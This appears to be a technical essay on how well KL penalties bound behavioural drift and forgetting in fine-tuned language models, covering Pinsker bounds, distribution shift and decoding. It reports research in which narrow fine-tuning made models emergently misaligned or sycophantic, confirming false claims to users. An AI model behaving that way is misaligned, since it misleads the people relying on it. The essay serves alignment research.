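By Pinsker's inequality, the average change in an event's probability over the prompts in use is at most √(C · K̄/2), where K̄ is the average KL divergence over the training prompts. To limit this change to 10 percentage points, a developer needs a K̄ of 0.0002 nats when C = 100, compared with 0.02 nats when C = 1. If the cap fails for a share δ of the prompts in use, the limit rises by at most δ.

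Developers don't know C in practice. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1 percent of the training prompts and 10 percent of the prompts in use. C is then at least 100, because the ratio for a topic is an average over its prompts, and at least one prompt must have a ratio that high. But counting topics never gives an upper limit, and counting can't give the ratio for individual prompts because most long prompts occur only once. If the training prompts cover only mathematics and users ask about anything else, C is infinite. Users also change what they ask after release, and attackers look for prompts on which the model misbehaves. In a conversation, each later prompt contains the policy's earlier answers, so the prompts in use depend on the policy.

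Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a related bound for a model that learns one task after another. Let B be the range of the old task's reward and H the maximum answer length. Let D̄ be the mean forward KL per token from the old policy, on the old task's prompts and the old policy's own answers. The average reward on the old task then changes by at most

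B · √( H · D̄ / 2 )

For a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, a D̄ of 0.0001 nats allows accuracy to change by up to 16 percentage points. Luo and colleagues point out that the KL on the current task's prompts can replace D̄ only when the two tasks' prompts are similar enough.

### A KL penalty on alignment examples

A developer can add prompts from outside the training task and compute the penalty on those. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested whether a small set of such prompts could stop unwanted behavior from spreading beyond the training task. The set was less than a quarter the size of the task data and didn't cover all the contexts in which the behavior appeared. They compared seven methods:

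| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mixed data | Adds the alignment examples to the training data, sometimes with extra weight |
| KL penalty | Penalizes KL from the starting model on the alignment examples |
| Representation constraint | Penalizes the mean squared distance from the starting model's hidden states on the alignment examples, at every layer |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the gradient on the alignment examples |
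| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the alignment examples in separate low-rank subspaces |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the weight update onto a subspace derived from the difference between the base and chat models' weights |

The first setting used Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment. The alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The aim was a model that gives bad advice on medical questions, as it was trained to, but answers everything else as before. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100. Answers below 80 counted as misaligned, and the original model never scored that low.

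Every method traded general alignment against learning the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and training longer with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further. Mixing in the 300 examples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight raised it, but the model then learned less of the task. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and the plots omit O-LoRA because it did so poorly. Results varied little between runs. Another group independently found that the KL penalty worked better than mixed data on the same medical dataset.

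The KL penalty and mixed data differ in the behavior they train toward as well as in method. The answers in the alignment set didn't come from Qwen3-8B, so mixed training taught the model another source's style, whereas the KL penalty held it to its own probabilities on the same text. Some of the answers were also good only relative to a worse alternative. Replying to a reader, Azarbal and colleagues agreed that a rerun with answers sampled from the reference model would be valuable. Without that rerun, the result shows only that a KL penalty makes better use of this dataset. The advantage may not hold for mixed data of higher quality.

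The second setting used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model and problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so the model always agreed. Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainders, which the data never mentioned explicitly. It also made the model sycophantic, meaning that it confirmed false claims even when it gave the right answer to a direct question. The effect was larger for mathematics than for capital cities or medical advice.

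The alignment data in this experiment corrected false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising, and gradient projection had the best combination of scores. However, the 95 percent confidence intervals over six runs were wide for every method and for training on the task alone, so the experiment doesn't establish a ranking. The representation constraint, which penalizes changes in hidden states, did better here than LDIFS did against emergent misalignment, perhaps because it covered every layer and used separate alignment data.

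### Protection fades with distance

In the sycophancy experiments, only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that topic, while data on more distant subjects did not. Azarbal and colleagues call the link between distance and success anecdotal, but it fits the formal result, because a penalty on one topic does not limit behavior on another.

Part of this pattern also appeared in a toy task. The same kind of model learned to name a color from the position of a point and a trigger word from one of seven categories, including foods, animals and positive emotions. It reached 100 percent accuracy, but after further training that changed the colors only for positive emotions, its accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

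Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. With five words from one category, the gains began to spread to other categories. Negative emotions, the category closest to the one that training had changed, were the hardest to protect. Adding examples with one random string, however, restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. So protection depended on distance from the changed topic as well as from the alignment data. This toy task used mixed data instead of a KL penalty, so it shows how protection can spread but not how far a KL penalty's protection would spread.

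Judging distance by topic is imprecise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff et al. (2026) found that the more the hidden states for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. Hidden states recorded before fine-tuning could also predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer might use this to find the prompts most likely to change and compute the KL on them. These findings are correlations, so they don't provide the missing cap C.

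### KL on the new task as a predictor

No theorem connects drift on training prompts to drift on other prompts, but the two may be correlated in practice. *RL's Razor* reports that the forward KL on the new task's prompts predicts how much of its other abilities a model forgets. If this held generally, developers could monitor forgetting without knowing which prompts to test, which would help because the set of earlier tasks is "vast or even unbounded".

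The main evidence comes from a small image task. A three-layer network learned to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any answer with the same parity as the digit shown counted as correct, so many different output distributions scored 100 percent. The experiment included supervised training with different choices of label, and RL with and without a KL penalty, with about 500 networks trained per method.

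R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve in each quantity accounts for:

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in hidden activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34, 0.58 and 0.58 |

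In the language-model experiments, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, so its typical error was still 54 percent as large as the error from always guessing the average. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The RL runs had no explicit KL penalty. The figures for activations and weights come only from the image task, so they are weak evidence about hidden-state penalties in language models.

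One experiment on the digit task provides evidence beyond correlation. It used labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least KL from the starting network. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did, which suggests that lowering the KL itself reduces forgetting.

RL tends toward solutions with a low KL because it starts from the policy's own answers. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, each update moves the policy toward its current distribution restricted to correct answers. As shown earlier, this is the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL from the current policy. *RL's Razor* proves that repeated updates end at the always-correct policy closest to the start, under assumptions that real neural networks don't generally satisfy. Supervised data can instead pull the policy toward any correct distribution, however distant.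 As an extreme example, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when a model mixes old and new kinds of answer, the supervised loss on new answers alone is lowest when the old kind has zero probability.

The high R² in the image task doesn't guarantee that a small KL on the new task limits forgetting. The network's input included a flag that was +1 for digits and −1 for clothing. A network could keep every digit prediction the same but change its answers whenever the flag was −1, so the KL on digits would be zero and forgetting could be total. Training on digits gives the network no incentive to do this, which helps explain why the correlation held. A reward that favors different behavior in a recognizable context might provide that incentive. *RL's Razor* leaves open why a larger KL on the new task disrupts old abilities.

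### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the relationship between forward KL on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, using language models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. They compared GRPO with supervised training on a larger model's answers and on the starting model's own correct answers. The correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would account for 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

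The relationship was also not monotonic:

| Starting model | Training method | New task | KL on the new task | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | Arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 points (a gain) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Larger model's answers | Instruction following | 61.1 | 26.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Own answers | General knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | Arithmetic puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9 points |
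| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Own answers | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 points |

Some of this may come from differences between the tasks, such as the length of their answers. Within each task, GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop. But in four of six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting. So KL reliably separated RL from supervised training but was a poor predictor of which supervised method would cause more forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

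They also ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with none. Forgetting was similar, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. They conclude that RL causes little forgetting mainly because it trains on the policy's own recent answers. Supervised training also caused little forgetting when it used new answers that the policy generated at the start of each epoch. A KL penalty may therefore help less in RL than in supervised training, where it greatly reduced emergent misalignment.

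Other experiments from 2026 are similarly mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports *RL's Razor*. In its tests on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, supervised training produced both the largest KL from the base model and the most forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) conflicts with it. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with supervised learning, then continued with RL. On tests of earlier abilities, the RL model was further from the original in KL than the supervised model, yet scored better. It also kept 68 percent of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the science questions, compared with 52 percent after supervised training alone. A KL bound allows this because it limits how much behavior changes and doesn't determine whether the change is for the worse. The experiment covered only one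 model.

RL can also cause substantial forgetting. *CFA* (2026) trained vision-language models with RL and recorded the largest drop on any benchmark outside the training task. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on navigation lost 1 to 2 percent. Without regularization, the same model lost 25 to 39 percent when trained on medical images or puzzles. On navigation, a 2-billion-parameter model lost 40 percent and an 8-billion-parameter model lost 15 to 23 percent. Neither the training method nor the model's size was enough to predict forgetting.

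### Does a KL penalty on one task protect other behavior?

A quantity can predict forgetting without being a good target for a penalty. Elcock and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming, computing the KL on those training texts, and measuring behavior on other subjects, such as refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Raising the penalty coefficient from zero to 0.5 roughly halved the average drift. Of 112 measurements, the number with a clear shift fell from 32 to 13, and the number clearly within 5 points of the original rose from 33 to 46. The other 53 measurements at 0.5 were inconclusive.

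This is good evidence that a KL penalty can have effects beyond the prompts it covers. But 13 measurements still shifted clearly at the strongest setting, and 33 did at a coefficient of 0.05, which was no better than without a penalty. The penalty also reduced beneficial changes. Each combination of model, method and dataset had only one training run.

A penalty on the training text worked less consistently in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), which taught models new facts from documents. When Qwen-2.5-3B was trained on synthetic news, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 37 to 24 percent without a penalty, but only to 36 percent with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The same coefficient did not help when the model was trained on biomedical text, where accuracy was 30 percent without the penalty and 28 percent with it. It also did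 not help Llama-3.1-8B trained on the news, whose instruction-following score fell from 85 to 68 without the penalty and to 65 with it.

### Further training

A KL penalty limits how far a policy's probabilities move from the reference model's while the penalty is active. If someone later trains the model without it, the earlier limit helps only if the later change also has a limit, which unpenalized training does not provide. The total variation distance from the reference is at most the sum of the distances moved in each stage, so a policy within 5 percentage points of the reference model stays within 8 if later training changes no event's probability by more than 3 points on the same prompts.

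Two models with identical outputs can also respond very differently to the same training. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer a probability of 0.1 percent. The log-odds of that answer equal w in the first model and 10v in the second, where w and v are trainable weights. The KL between the models is zero. One gradient step at a learning rate of 0.05, on one example of the harmful answer, raises its probability to 0.105 percent in the first model and 13 percent in the second. A KL penalty is the same for both models before this step, because it depends only on their current outputs.

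*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tested how easily misalignment can be induced and removed. It fine-tuned models on a narrow dataset to make them misaligned, then trained them on aligned examples. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of that effect came from a difference in answer length between the datasets. After the experimenters equalized the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, so good behavior after one round of training did not indicate that it would survive the next.

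Skills that a model learns late in training may be especially fragile. When *Updating Parametric Knowledge* trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the news passages, the model's math accuracy fell from 50 to 24 percent, slightly below the 27 percent of the base model before any instruction training. Its instruction-following score fell from 81 to 66, against 57 for the base model. Scores fell much less on several benchmarks where instruction training had made little difference. Refusals and other safety behaviors also come largely from late training, so they may be fragile too, although these benchmarks didn't measure them.

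Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in sequence, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO and no KL penalty, average accuracy across the tasks was 59.3 percent when measured just after training on each one, and 48.5 percent when measured after training on all five. With a KL penalty on the current task, the figures were 58.7 and 52.2 percent. The penalty helped retention at this size, but not consistently across the three model sizes tested, and it always reduced learning of the new tasks.

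The paper's method penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It reached 67.3 percent at the end, compared with 55.9 percent for GSPO, the best of the other RL methods. It also led to a much lower KL than GSPO on the earlier tasks' prompts. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2 percent. In *RL's Razor*, the total change in weights predicted forgetting poorly, but limiting changes to the right weights can evidently reduce forgetting. The method still doesn't bound behavioral drift, because it doesn't measure the outputs.

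### Greedy decoding and temperature

A KL penalty compares the probabilities from which the policy and the reference model ordinarily sample. *Greedy decoding* instead always takes the most likely token. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" 51 percent and "no" 49 percent, and the policy gives them 49 and 51 percent. The KL is 0.0008 nats, and the two models behave almost identically with ordinary sampling, but with greedy decoding the reference model always outputs "yes" and the policy always outputs "no".

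Low *temperatures* fall between sampling and greedy decoding. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, which exaggerates differences between likely and unlikely tokens:

| Temperature | "Yes" under the reference model | "Yes" under the policy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 0.0008 nats |
| 0.5 | 52% | 48% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 2% | 3.9 |
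| Greedy | 100% | 0% | Infinite |

This is consistent with the earlier result that Pinsker's inequality holds after any fixed process acts on the outputs, because greedy decoding acts on the probabilities before any output exists. Majority voting over n sampled answers does act on outputs, so Pinsker's inequality still gives a bound, with n times the KL. With 1,001 votes in the example above, the majority answer is "yes" 74 percent of the time for the reference model and 26 percent for the policy. This 48-point change is within the 63-point limit that Pinsker's inequality gives for a total KL of 0.8 nats.

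Cutting off unlikely tokens can also magnify a small difference between the policy and the reference model. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 95 percent. If the reference model gives "yes" 95.1 percent and "no" 4.9 percent, only "yes" is kept, so it never outputs "no". A policy that gives "yes" 94.9 percent keeps both tokens and outputs "no" 5.1 percent of the time, although the KL between the two models before the cutoff is only 0.00004 nats.

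Call the gap in probability between the reference model's two most likely tokens its *lead*. Under greedy decoding, the policy picks the same token as the reference model if the lead is more than twice the total variation between the two models at that prefix. By Pinsker's inequality, a lead of more than √(2 · KL) is enough, which at 0.0008 nats means more than 4 percentage points. If this holds at every position of the reference model's greedy answer, the policy writes exactly the same answer, but one near-tie can be enough to change the rest of the text. A developer can also run both models over the reference model's answer and compare their top tokens.

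The average KL on sampled answers doesn't show that this condition holds. Suppose every token of a 500-token greedy answer has a probability of 90 percent. The chance of sampling the whole answer is about 1 in 10²³, so the training code would almost never compute the KL at the answer's later prefixes.

Greedy tests can hide drift as well as exaggerate it. If the probability of a harmful first token rises from 0.1 to 49 percent while a refusal still has 51 percent, greedy decoding produces a refusal every time, but a user who samples gets the harmful token about half the time. Elcock and colleagues sampled answers during RL, at a temperature of 1.0 for mathematics and 0.7 for programming, but scored most of their tests with greedy decoding or by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. Their results therefore show changes in the models' preferred answers better than changes in rare ones.

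### Which bounds survive

A KL measured over the first 500 tokens of an answer limits changes only in those tokens, so longer answers can drift further. The rate of divergence might increase after token 500, but even if it stayed the same, a KL of 0.02 nats over 500 tokens would become 0.2 nats over 5,000, and the limit on the change in any event's probability would rise from 10 to 32 percentage points.

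The table shows when a known value of each surrogate still limits drift after a shift. The first column includes the conditions each surrogate needs to give any bound. C is the cap on the density ratio, and f is a rare prompt's share of the training prompts. A "later limit" is a known limit on the total variation that further training adds on the same prompts. For the final hidden state, D is the largest distance between unembedding rows, and Δh is the change in that state.

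| Surrogate | New topic | Rare prompt | Policy-generated prefix | Longer answers | Greedy decoding | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL on the policy's answers | With a known C | Up to 1/f times the average | Yes | Only for the length measured | If the lead exceeds √(2 · KL) at every greedy prefix | With a later limit |
| Sampled estimate (many samples, capped log-ratios) | With a known C | Up to 1/f times the average | If the current policy drew the tokens | Only for the length measured | No | With a later limit |
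| Top-k with a tail bucket (tiny tail mass, known smallest reference probability) | With a known C | Up to 1/f times the average | If the policy wrote the text | Only for the length measured | If the lead exceeds √(2 · upper bound on KL) at every greedy prefix | With a later limit |
| Mean KL per token (known maximum length) | With a known C | Up to 1/f times the average, times the maximum length | If the policy wrote the text | Only after a new measurement on longer answers | No, because the mean can hide a near-tie | With a later limit |
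| Distance between final hidden states (after normalization, frozen unembedding) | With a known C | Up to 1/f times the average | If the policy wrote the text | Only for the length measured | If the top logit leads by more than D‖Δh‖ at every greedy prefix | With a later limit |
| Sparse autoencoder features | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Exact forward KL from cached values (the reference model wrote the answers) | With a known C | Up to 1/f times the average | Limits the total change, but not what follows a rare prefix | Only for the length stored | If the cache holds the reference model's greedy answer and the lead exceeds √(2 · KL) throughout | With a later limit |
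| Moving reference (known total-variation limit for every step) | With a known C | Up to 1/f times the sum of the limits | If each limit covers the final policy's prefixes | Only for the length measured | If the lead exceeds twice the sum of the limits at every greedy prefix | With a later limit |
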